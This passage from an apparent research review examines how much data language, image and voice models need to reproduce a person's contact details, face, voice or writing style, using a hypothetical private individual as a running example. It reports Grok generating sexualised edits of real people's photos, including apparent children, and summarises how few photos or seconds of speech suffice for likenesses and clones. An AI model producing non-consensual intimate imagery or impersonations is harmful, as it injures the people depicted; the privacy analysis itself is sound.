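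Both studies, like the earlier work, gave the attacker a lot of context. Szep and colleagues found that success rose sharply as the prompt grew from 25 to 50 tokens and only slightly after that. An attacker would rarely have such a prompt without access to something like the original documents.

### Contact details from the web

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested real contact details from pretraining data instead of planted ones. They searched the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and checked by hand that 483 of the strings they found were real email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). They then gave six Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text that came before each of the 483 strings.

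The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6% of the items exactly, compared with 2.7% for the smallest, with 160 million. The rate varied even more by type of data.

| Type | Items | Repeated by the 160-million-weight model | Repeated by the 6.9-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 127 | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers | 61 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
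| Phone numbers with country code | 81 | 1.2% | 4.9% |

For phone numbers, this comes to 6 of 142, or about 4%, in the largest model. That is close to the 3.0% that Makhlouf and colleagues recovered for numbers occurring 6 to 13 times, although the two tests are quite different. Subramani and colleagues didn't report how often each item occurred in the Pile, so their results don't establish a threshold. Some of the email addresses may belong to mailing lists that appear on thousands of pages. Others may be easy to guess because an address often contains a name that appears just before it.

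Subramani and colleagues found similar scores about halfway through pretraining and at the end, so the second half of training made little difference. They also tried shorter prompts, and even with ten tokens, the largest model's output still somewhat resembled the correct detail.

A model's design also affects how much it repeats. Luo and colleagues tested diffusion language models, which start with a row of hidden tokens and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Given the same preceding text, these models repeated substantially less personal information than standard models. They repeated more when they used more rounds and filled in fewer tokens in each.

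### Biographies planted in pretraining data

In a controlled pretraining experiment, Wei and colleagues inserted invented biographies 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times into training sets of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each biography gave a person's nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and a long random ID.

With the same biographies inserted the same number of times, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion. The model with 8 billion weights memorised details after fewer copies than the one with 1 billion. Sixteen copies were enough for near-perfect inference when the attacker knew most of a biography, but that number can't be treated as a threshold for commercial models. Developers train those on many trillions of tokens, which should raise the threshold, while the largest ones also have far more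 weights, which should lower it. The experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

Models also memorised some details about a person better than others. Wei and colleagues could recover email addresses accurately even when the prompt contained little more than the person's name. They could recover the random ID when the prompt included the rest of the biography, but when it gave only the name, the models continued with a generic statement. In one of their tests, a model identified the right occupation less than half the time even after training on many copies of the biography, although it was nearly perfect on most other details.

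They also inserted chats in which speakers with invented usernames played assigned characters. Given a description of a character and ten usernames, the 8-billion-weight model chose the right username 34% of the time for chats repeated 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. When it had to match a username to a description, its accuracy was close to guessing. This suggests that a model could connect the forum name of someone like Hanna with interests she never listed in one place, but the effect was weak even after far more repetition than most forum posts receive.

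### Reciting a sentence and knowing a fact

In all these tests, the model completes text that resembles its training data, but most people who wanted to know something about Hanna would ask a question. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) showed that a model may be able to complete such text without being able to answer questions about the facts in it.

In one experiment, researchers invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their date and place of birth, university, subject studied, employer and place of work. They trained a small model on the biographies until it could predict these details almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same questions about the other half.

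| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, always in the same words and order | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and orders | 96.6% |

A larger model also failed to answer questions about the people left out of the fine-tuning, even after training on a single version of each biography 1,350 times.

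Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to where the model stores each fact. They trained simple classifiers to read details from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. When the model had trained on a single version of each biography, the classifiers could barely read the employer until the words immediately before it. The model had attached the employer to the preceding details, roughly as "the person born on this date who studied at this university works here", rather than to the name. With five varied versions, the classifiers could read all six details as soon as the model had processed the name. The model can then answer a question that gives only the name.

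A model can also reach this result without varied biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions and answers into the original training instead of adding them later, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the remaining people from a single biography each. Including some people with many varied biographies also improved the answers about people who had only one. The web contains a lot of text about celebrities, so a model trained on it may learn from them how to store and retrieve facts about people like Hanna.

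The paraphrasing experiment by Wei and colleagues fits this account. When the attacker knew everything except one detail, the 8-billion-weight model could choose the missing detail in 100% of cases after training on exact copies and in 89% after training on reworded ones. When the attacker knew only the name and there were many copies of the biographies, the model trained on reworded versions did better. So if Hanna's number appears on twelve copies of one directory page, a model may be able to complete that page but not answer a question about her. If it appears on twelve differently written pages, the model may be slightly less likely to repeat a page verbatim and more likely to answer correctly.

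### Counting documents in real training data

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of documents in real pretraining data that mention both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

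People who could look at the relevant text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions were not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. The second version was much less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the model had learned the answers from those documents. The difference was small for questions with few relevant documents, because both versions did badly on them.

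The count of ten is inexact. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the matching documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten matches correspond to perhaps three or four documents that state the fact. Accuracy also depended on how often the subject and the answer appeared together. When a pair appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. By the same logic, Hanna's 300 forum posts would do little to help a model learn her phone number if none of them contains it.

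The 25% is not an estimate of how often a model would reproduce Hanna's phone number from ten pages. BLOOM is an old model, and newer ones answer trivia questions far better. But a trivia answer is often a well-known city or person, which a model can partly guess, while it could guess only the area code of a phone number.

### How much fits in the weights

A model's weights can hold only a limited amount of information, which researchers measure in bits. One bit is enough to specify one of two equally likely options. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits to store, and a complete set of details from one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies takes about 47.6, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025).

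Morris and colleagues measured the limit with random sequences of tokens. They count a text as memorised to the extent that having the model lets the text be encoded in fewer bits. For ordinary text, they subtract what a reference model could predict from general patterns of language. Random sequences contain no such patterns, so everything a model retains about them is memorisation. As they enlarged the training set, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

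On ordinary text, the models memorised individual examples until they reached their capacity. With more data, they memorised less about each example and relied more on general patterns. At 3.6 bits per weight, an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens has room for about 0.002 bits per training token. An even split would give a 500-token page about one bit, far too little to store a phone number. But models don't divide their capacity evenly, and repetition is one of the main factors that determine which details get a larger share.

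*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with another family of small models and found about 0.78 bits per weight, so the figure of 3.6 does not apply to all models. The paper also notes that such measurements show how much the models stored during training, which may be less than they could hold.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured a lower capacity for facts that a model can use than Morris and colleagues found for random sequences. Their models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact had 1,000 exposures in varied wording, and about 1 bit when it had 100. When seven-eighths of the training text was "junk" that also took up capacity, the capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by another factor of 20. The table converts these results into the number of invented biographies that a model with a billion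 weights could hold.

| Training | Bits per weight | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 42 million |
| 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 21 million |
| 100 exposures per fact, with junk text | 0.05 | 1 million |

These numbers describe how many facts a full model can hold and don't directly measure how many exposures one fact needs. The canary experiments show that fewer than a hundred can be enough. But the comparison does help explain why models trained on the open web have the most trouble storing rare facts. With 1,000 exposures per fact and the same share of junk text, the models still stored about 0.8 bits per weight, compared with 2 bits without the junk.

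Junk text caused less loss when the useful text was easier to recognise. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much as every Wikipedia page might carry the site's address, the loss fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. For the same reason, a model could retain more from a well-structured staff directory than from passing mentions in forum threads, although the experiment did not test this.

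### Below the threshold

A model that hasn't retained Hanna's number still gives every possible next token a probability, and if it answers, it builds the answer from general patterns. *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2024) notes that language models have trouble with rarely mentioned subjects and often hallucinate, stating invented facts as if they were true.

Some of these inventions are correct. Wei and colleagues found that even their models trained without the inserted biographies could often name an invented person's nationality from their name, because the models had learned which names are common in which countries. In the Pythia experiment, Subramani and colleagues found that models reproduced a phone number's area code about five times as often as the whole number. A model asked about Hanna Brandt might therefore say that she is German and give a phone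 number with a plausible area code and made-up digits after it. If seven digits remain, the guess has a one in ten million chance of being right.

The mixture makes errors hard to recognise because the plausible parts make the rest more believable. Asking several times helps somewhat, since made-up digits tend to change from one answer to the next. But a model may give the same nationality every time based on her name alone, so consistent answers don't prove that it has retained anything about her.

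How often models invent facts about ordinary people is poorly measured. The extraction studies count correct completions and treat everything else as a failure, whether the model declined to answer, produced a generic sentence or gave a stranger's phone number. A low extraction rate is good for Hanna's privacy, but it doesn't protect her from false statements or protect the person whose number the model gives out as hers.

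All of these thresholds apply to facts a model recalls from its weights, without looking anything up. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy depended much less on the number of training documents when a system could fetch a relevant page while answering.

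## How many photographs or seconds of speech make a convincing likeness?

A text-to-image model, which draws pictures from written descriptions, can memorize a person's face and draw it when a user types their name. Older models needed a few hundred photos of the person in their training data to do this. Even without those photos in the training data, a user can fine-tune a model on a few pictures of the person or supply a single one as a reference. Voice cloning now takes only a few seconds of speech, although a clone that convinces strangers can still differ from the original in accent and manner.

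### Faces learned in pretraining

In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many images of a person or an art style a model needs in its pretraining data before it can imitate them. They tested three versions of Stable Diffusion and an earlier model, LDM, because the training images and captions of all four are public. These are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains.

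The direct way to find how many photos a model needs to imitate someone would be to train it many times with different numbers of photos of that person. Verma and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $10 million for someone with 100,000 photos, so they compared different people within one already trained model. They drew up four lists of 400 names each, covering celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists.

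The researchers searched the captions in the training data for each name. Only about 60% of the images this found showed the right person or style, because a caption that mentions someone may belong to a picture of someone else. The researchers compared each image with up to ten checked reference images and discarded the mismatches. Each model then generated 1,000 images per name, 200 for each of five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of X".

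To compare faces, they used a face-recognition model that turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity between two face embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the faces have nothing in common. A person's imitation score is the average similarity between the generated images and the ten training photos that most resemble them. Verma and colleagues then sorted the people by number of training images and used a change-detection algorithm to find points where the average imitation score shifts. They took the first of these points as the imitation threshold.

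| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

For faces, the thresholds run from 284 to 626 images. Verma and colleagues give an overall range of 200 to 700. The preprint, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024), gave 200 to 600. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the revision raised the threshold for politicians from 234 to 284 and the one for classical art from 112 to 304, with the same model and training data. Between the two versions, the team changed how it calculated the score and began averaging each threshold over 1,000 random subsets of the names. Even in the final version, the threshold of 399 celebrity photos has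 a margin of 85 either way.

The scores agree fairly well with human judgment. Fifteen participants rated how closely generated images resembled 40 celebrities, half of them above the threshold and half below. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the imitation scores. If a rating of at least 3 out of 5 counts as a successful imitation, the threshold and the ratings led to the same classification for 33 of the 40 celebrities.

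But an imitation can count as successful in this sense without being a close likeness. Verma and colleagues required a similarity of 0.46 to decide that two real photos showed the same person, yet politicians above the imitation threshold had an average imitation score of only 0.26 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Single images can be much better than the average, but the threshold marks where a resemblance begins, and a convincing photograph probably takes more training images.

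### Three assumptions behind the threshold

Comparing different people can replace retraining only if people with equal numbers of photos are equally easy for the model to learn. Verma and colleagues checked this by comparing people whose counts differed by fewer than ten images. The average difference in score was 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. But positive and negative differences cancel out in these averages, so they could be close to zero even if the two people in many pairs had very different scores.

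The method also assumes that the likeness depends on the number of photos and not on something else that varies with it. To test this, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten politicians who became well known after its training data was collected. They mixed between 50 and 800 photos of a politician with 10,000 random images and trained the model for a single pass over the mix.

| Photos of the politician | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 800 |
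|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average imitation score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

With 250 photos, the score reached 0.26, the average for politicians above the pretraining threshold. The original method had put the threshold for this model at 234, and Verma and colleagues take the close match as confirmation. The experiment is good evidence that more photos cause a better likeness, but weaker evidence for a threshold near 250, because the score rises gradually and its largest jump comes between 50 and 100 photos. Requiring a score of 0.16 would have put the threshold at 100 photos, and requiring 0.31 would have put it at 500.

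The match between 250 and 234 may also be partly a coincidence. In fine-tuning, 250 photos made up about 2% of the data, while 234 photos in the original dataset of 2.3 billion images are about one in ten million. In the biography experiment by Wei and colleagues, models memorised less from the same number of copies when they were trained on more other data. The same probably applies to faces.

The last assumption is that every photo of a person contributes equally. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 20 different random samples of 400 photos per politician. The scores varied by only 0.02 to 0.03 around averages of 0.30 to 0.38. Random batches of 400 are therefore about equally useful, but individual photos may not be, because good and bad ones could even out within each batch.

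Other results from the same study suggest that photos of a person alone contribute more to a likeness than group photos, which give the model several faces to connect with a name. Cacee Cobb, a celebrity with 706 training images, had a low imitation score, and only six of those images showed her alone. Politicians had about twice as many solo images as celebrities, which may explain their lower thresholds.

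Names cause errors too. The actor Thandiwe Newton had a score of 0.26 with only 172 images, while people with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Another 12,177 images used the older spelling "Thandie". Verma and colleagues attribute most such exceptions to aliases. They also stress that their method estimates a threshold for a whole group, such as celebrities, and can't give one for a particular person.

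Hanna has forty public photos, far fewer than any figure in the table, and a model could connect them with her name only if the captions mention it. Stable Diffusion would therefore be unlikely to produce a likeness of her from her name alone.

### Newer image models

The first Stable Diffusion models date from 2022. Developers of newer models mostly don't disclose their training data in full, so outsiders can't count a person's photos in the same way. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used fame, measured by views of a person's English Wikipedia page, as a substitute for the photo count. They chose 1,269 people, from film stars to people whose pages hardly anyone reads, and tested two models from the SDXL family, which succeeded the versions above, and two from the Flux family.

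In all four models, the generated faces of more famous people tended to look more like their real photos, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. For an unfamiliar name, a model typically generates a different face each time, fitting the gender and origin the name suggests. Alper and colleagues used this to test, without a photo of the person, whether a model has retained their face. They paired each real name with a similar invented one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. They measured how much the four faces generated for each name varied, and how closely their average resembled the average for other names.

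For the standard SDXL model, the test separated real from invented names with an AUC of 0.86 overall and 0.95 for the more famous half. For the least famous tenth, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56 across the four models, about the same as guessing. Unlike even those people, Hanna Brandt has no Wikipedia page, so a model asked to draw her would probably produce a plausible German woman who looks nothing like her, just as a language model might give a plausible phone number that isn't hers.

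A newer model doesn't necessarily retain more faces. The SDXL models' images of the celebrity Casey Wilson scored above 0.37 for similarity to her real photo, while the Flux models' images scored below 0.07. Alper and colleagues mention that users speculate that Flux's developer rewrote the captions of its training images or removed people's names from them. If so, even thousands of photos might not have been enough for Flux to learn whose face they showed.

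### A few photographs

An image model that can't draw someone from their name can learn their face from a few photos. DreamBooth and similar methods fine-tune the model on pictures of one person and link the face to a chosen word, which users can then put in any description. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), a paper on defences against this kind of imitation, notes that such methods typically need several images per person, and uses four in its experiments.

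Yet 50 photos produced almost no likeness in the experiment with the ten politicians, mainly because the model processed each photo only once, among 10,000 others. DreamBooth-style training repeats the same few photos many times with little else in between. The model can already draw faces in general, so it only has to learn how this person's face differs from others. Language models likewise memorise a phone number from fewer copies in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

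Many people now use low-rank adapters (LoRA), the fine-tuning method described earlier. The added weights fit in a separate file that its creator can share. Anyone who downloads the file can then generate pictures of the person in the training photos without having any photos of them.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), of the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how common such files are in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They analysed the descriptions and other metadata of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, two websites where people share AI models. They identified almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022.

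About 96% of the models depicted women, and many showed signs that they were meant for making intimate images without the person's consent. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Makers could train an adapter on as few as 20 images in about 15 minutes with a consumer-grade computer. Some of the models build on Flux, which shows that a base model's failure to recognise people's names does little to protect them once someone has their photos.

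The figure of 20 images is the number makers used in practice, not a measured threshold. The Oxford researchers did not generate images to test how good the likeness was, and download counts don't measure how many pictures people made. Experiments with four photos show that four can be enough for a likeness, but not how much worse the result would be with two or how much better with forty. Hanna's public photos would still be enough to train an adapter like those the Oxford researchers found.

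### One photograph

Other systems skip the training for each new person. An encoder network turns a reference photo into an embedding or a similar set of numbers, and a generator draws a face from those numbers. The developer trains the system on groups of photos, with one person per group. *HiFi-Portrait* (2025) used one photo from each group as the target and gave the model one to four others as references. The model learned to carry any face over from reference photos to a new picture, so a user can supply photos of a stranger without changing the model's weights.

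The encoder and generator need fewer photos of a person because they have already learned from many other people how faces differ. The photos only have to show where that person's face falls within that range. One clear photo gives most of that information, although it can't show the person's profile or how they look when they laugh.

*AnyPhoto* (2026) describes a system that generates images of people from one reference photo of each. Its developers tested it on people who were not in the training data, asking it to recreate the scene in a real photo of one to four people. On average, the generated face had a similarity of 0.424 to the person's face in the real photo and 0.587 to their face in the reference photo. The higher second figure suggests that the system partly copied the reference, for example its expression or lighting, when it should have shown the person in new circumstances.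 Gemini's copying of whole sentences inflated its style scores in a similar way.

Even so, a similarity of 0.424 from one photo is well above the 0.26 average for politicians with hundreds of photos in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data. The tests used different faces and comparison photos, so the exact size of the gap means little.

*MYSTIQUE* (2026) lists several other weaknesses of similarity scores as measures of likeness. Face-recognition software responds little to the shape of the face, and it can miss fine detail because it is trained to work with poor images. It also favours image generators that were trained using the same software. For these reasons, *MYSTIQUE* used human judgements of likeness in its own tests. Alper and colleagues found that people's ratings of likeness had a correlation of 0.74 with the software's scores for white faces, but only 0.36 for Asian ones.

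An average similarity score also doesn't show how often a system fails, so *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) reports a match rate as well, which is the share of images whose similarity exceeds a cut-off. If one system always scores 0.5 and another alternates between 0.8 and 0.2, both average 0.5, but with a cut-off of 0.46 their match rates are 100% and 50%. An imitator who can generate a hundred pictures and pick the best one can succeed even with a low match rate.

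### Editing a real photo

Image editing makes a likeness even easier to produce, because the face is already in the picture and the model only has to keep it recognisable while changing the clothes or background. In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. SpaceDaily reported that users could alter online images of real people with short written requests, and that many used the feature to make those people appear undressed.

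Grok generated more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to a press report in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

These numbers don't measure how many real people's photos users altered. The estimate of three million rests on a sample that an AI tool classified, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that it also includes pictures Grok made from a written description alone. *Grok’d*, by the research organisation Centre for Information Resilience, looked at requests instead. In a sample of 1,625 abusive requests from a single day, 72% concerned images of women, and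 98% of those were sexualised. The sample contained only abusive requests, so it can't show what share of all requests were abusive.

On 9 January xAI restricted editing to paying users, and five days later X limited Grok's ability to undress real people. Such restrictions, like consent checks and likeness laws, affect what people may do with a tool but don't change how much data it needs, which for Hanna is one of her forty photos.

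### From hours of speech to seconds

Speech synthesis has gone through a similar change. Older systems learned one voice at a time, while newer ones learn mostly from other speakers and use only a short sample of the voice they imitate. Tacotron 2, which Google researchers presented in 2017, was trained on about 25 hours of recordings of a single speaker. VALL-E, a Microsoft system from 2023, could imitate a new voice from a three-second recording, after training on 60,000 hours of speech by thousands of other people.

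*Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer* (Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how voice cloning systems commonly work. An encoder turns the reference clip into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. A generator takes this embedding and a text, and produces speech that should match the text in that voice. If the encoder works well, two clips of the same speaker have similar embeddings even when the words differ, so the generator can produce sentences that the person never recorded.

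Two recent listening studies used reference recordings shorter than Hanna's fifteen-second clip. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid used a commercial system from ElevenLabs to clone 220 speakers from their responses to two prompts. Clips in the study averaged 5.4 seconds, so the two responses probably provided about ten seconds of speech per person. Zhou and colleagues gave three systems a single sentence, which lasted about five seconds on average.

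More speech doesn't necessarily give a more faithful clone. When Zhou and colleagues joined seven sentences into a reference of about 37 seconds, the clones changed the voices in the same ways as clones made from a shorter reference. The comparison covered only two lengths and measured how the voices changed, not how often listeners accepted them as the same person. A few seconds is therefore known to work for many voices, but the minimum could be lower.

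### Sounding human

A voice clone can sound human without sounding like the person it copies. In the naturalness part of their study, Barrington and colleagues played single clips, half genuine and half cloned, to 300 listeners and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. Listeners judged 67.4% of the genuine clips and 39.2% of the clones to be real. They were somewhat more accurate on longer clips.

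Zhou and colleagues found that people rated voice clones as more humanlike than the original recordings. They recorded 86 people in the United States who were not native speakers of English and cloned their voices with ElevenLabs, Coqui-XTTS and Chatterbox. To prevent a system from copying the recording, they gave it one sentence as a reference and had it speak the next one in the text. Then 177 people who spoke only English rated a mix of clones and originals from 1 to 5 on several qualities, without knowing which were which.

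Both results can be right. In the first study, listeners heard examples of AI voices beforehand and had to decide whether a machine produced the voice. In the second, they judged only whether the clip sounded humanlike, a term the researchers deliberately left ambiguous. Some raters may have given higher marks to fluent speech in a familiar accent. Clear speech could also have helped. The Acoustical Society of America (2026) reported that two researchers in London found clones easier to understand in background noise than the people they copy.

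### Sounding like the person to strangers

For the identity part of their study, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 other listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The clips in each pair had different words, and the instructions did not mention AI. The median listener judged a clone and its original to be the same person in 83.3% of trials.

The study also paired speakers with their closest match among the other people in a group of 220, found by comparing speaker embeddings. The median listener called these pairs the same person in only 11.1% of trials, so listeners weren't just answering "same" every time. The clones were therefore much closer to the original voices than these matches were.

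Listeners still accepted the clones less reliably than real recordings: 58.6% accepted every genuine pair they heard, while only 26.6% accepted every pair with a clone. Each listener heard only about seven pairs of each kind, so the percentages for individual listeners are coarse. In the *VIPBench* test described earlier, clones fell short of genuine recordings by a similar proportion.

Zhou and colleagues found consistent differences between voice clones and the original recordings, though they did not ask raters whether a clone sounded like its original. Raters gave the clones an average warmth rating of 2.8, compared with 2.4 for the recordings. They also found the clones more authoritative and more like a customer-service voice, and were more willing to trust instructions from them. Accent was among the largest differences. Software that classifies English accents assigned every Coqui-XTTS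 clone to a variety such as American or British English, and the other two cloning systems shifted 78% of the non-native speakers in the same way, according to the study's project page.

The clones also became more like one another, and the speakers were harder for software to tell apart. The effect grew when the researchers used Chatterbox to clone a voice, then cloned the clone, and repeated this 50 times. By the end, the embeddings of the male and female voices had merged into a single cluster. A generator trained on many speakers seems to shift each voice towards the kind of speech most common in its training data, and a short sample is not enough to prevent this.

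This may help explain why the clones in Barrington and colleagues' study were so convincing. All the speakers were native English speakers living in the United States, so they had less of an accent to lose. If Hanna speaks English with a German accent, her clone might sound recognisably like her but with an American accent. A stranger who had heard her only once might miss the change or put it down to the recording.

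### Fooling people who know the voice

Neither listening study tested friends or relatives of the speakers. Listeners in Barrington's study heard an unfamiliar voice in one clip and immediately compared it with another. Someone who has known Hanna for years can also draw on her accent, rhythm and usual phrases. Zhou and colleagues found that clones altered accent and rhythm, among other features, which gives some reason to expect that familiar listeners would reject more of them. But a relative who answers the phone isn't comparing two recordings and may have no reason to doubt the caller.

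Public figures provide some indirect evidence, because many listeners know their voices. In January 2024, before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, tens of thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The man who produced the clone received $150, so such a clone is cheap to make, but the call doesn't show how many of the people who answered believed they were hearing Biden.

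Barrington and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants told real political speeches from fabricated ones with at least 80% accuracy. They did worse with audio alone, but still better than guessing. That result may not carry over to private calls, because political speeches have a characteristic rhythm and content, and a listener who knows a politician's views may recognise a fake from what it says, however good the voice is.

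## How much writing does a model need to write like someone?

A few pages of a person's writing are usually not enough for a language model to reproduce their style, whereas a few seconds of speech are enough for a recognisable voice clone. When someone puts writing samples in the prompt, the first few help and further ones add little. Fine-tuning on an author's collected works has produced imitations that readers prefer to those of trained human writers. A model that has retained enough of a person's writing from pretraining may need no samples, though only the model that wrote such imitations has been shown to recognise them.

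### How researchers score an imitation

Authorship verification software compares two texts and decides whether the same person wrote them. The same-author cut-off of about 0.26 mentioned earlier comes from Amazon product reviews by 2,144 people, which Gupta and Ishihara compared in pairs. The average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people, although the two sets of distances overlapped somewhat. Authorship attribution instead picks the most likely writer from a fixed list.

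AI-text detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram estimate whether a machine wrote a text, regardless of whose style it imitates. Human readers can judge which of two texts sounds more like the author.

These tests can disagree because they respond to different features. Verification and attribution software may recognise a writer's usual subjects as well as their style. A text can pass a detector without resembling the target's writing, or share the target's favourite words and still read like a chatbot. Human readers notice tone and clichés but often miss small regularities. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes a man who murdered his wife and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists could still tell the two apart because he used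 semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

### A few samples in the prompt

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model could imitate 400 everyday writers of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. They summarised a real text by each writer and asked the model to write a new text from the summary. The model received either no samples of the person's writing or five samples, each typically a few hundred words long. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

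| Type of writing | Accepted as the same author: no samples | Five samples | Author among the top five guesses: no samples | Five samples | Passed GPTZero as human: no samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 97% | 88% | 92% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Emails | 86% | 96% | 29% | 60% | 2% | 54% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 66% | 19% | 36% | 1% | 21% |
| Blogs | 10% | 21% | 20% | 44% | 1% | 19% |

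Samples helped on every measure, but they contributed little to some of the highest scores. The verifier accepted 94% of the news articles that Gemini wrote without seeing any of the journalist's work, so that result can't be due to a style learned from samples. Wang and colleagues suggest that news articles are easy to attribute because journalists cover distinct topics, which the summaries reveal.

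The tests gave very different results on the blogs. The verifier accepted only about a fifth of the imitations. Another test compared word categories, punctuation and similar features with a profile of each blogger. Averaged over three models, 83% of imitations were closer to the target's profile than to other people's, about the same as for the bloggers' genuine posts (82%).

Wang and colleagues tried two, four, six, eight and ten samples, and none of their four measures changed much, so most of the benefit seems to come from the first two. The choice of samples mattered more. When they picked five emails on the same topic as the target text, the right author was among the top five guesses 36% of the time, down from 69%. They think a narrow selection shows the model too little of the person's range.

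Zeng and Nini got a very different result when they gave GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. Six methods for verifying authorship rejected most of the imitations. Elaborate prompts, including one that made the model draft several plans and vote on them, worked no better than a one-sentence instruction.

Zeng and Nini point out that Wang and colleagues used a verifier they had built themselves, not an established forensic method. The topics of the imitations probably matter too. Wang and colleagues' summaries came from the target's own emails, so the imitations covered topics that person had written about. In Zeng and Nini's experiment, all imitations in the same genre were based on one text by another writer, so the topic could not help the imitation. This makes their experiment the better test of style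 alone, but an imitator who knows what someone usually writes about may do better than its results suggest.

The rejections may also exaggerate how poor the imitations were. Some verifiers rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. One of them, LUAR, had a rejection rate on emails 69% higher than its usual rate. The imitations used a more varied vocabulary and repeated themselves less than the people they imitated. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR may partly be detecting machine-written text, in which case a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the target's style is missing.

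More sophisticated attempts can also fool verifiers. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 experiment by Alperin and colleagues in which strategic attacks with open models succeeded in up to 78% of impersonations.

### Copying and consistency

Gupta and Ishihara tested newer models with simple prompts. Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a review of a different kind of product. An imitation passed if its distance from the samples was below the cut-off for treating texts as the work of the same author.

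| Model | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Even these low rates come from favourable conditions. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 reviewers whose writing varied least from one review to the next. Each person's chosen reviews were only 0.13 apart on average, about half the cut-off, so an imitation could pass even if it was much less like the samples than they were like each other.

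Extensive copying was behind Gemini's lead. With the simple prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples. Gupta and Ishihara found 58 such matches among the reviewers' own reviews. A second prompt that strongly instructed Gemini not to copy only reduced its total to 690.

Most of the other models instead reused fewer phrases from the samples than the reviewers reused from their own earlier reviews. People have favourite expressions, and a remark that someone puts at the end of every review is part of their style. A good imitation therefore needs to repeat the right phrases about as often as the person does.

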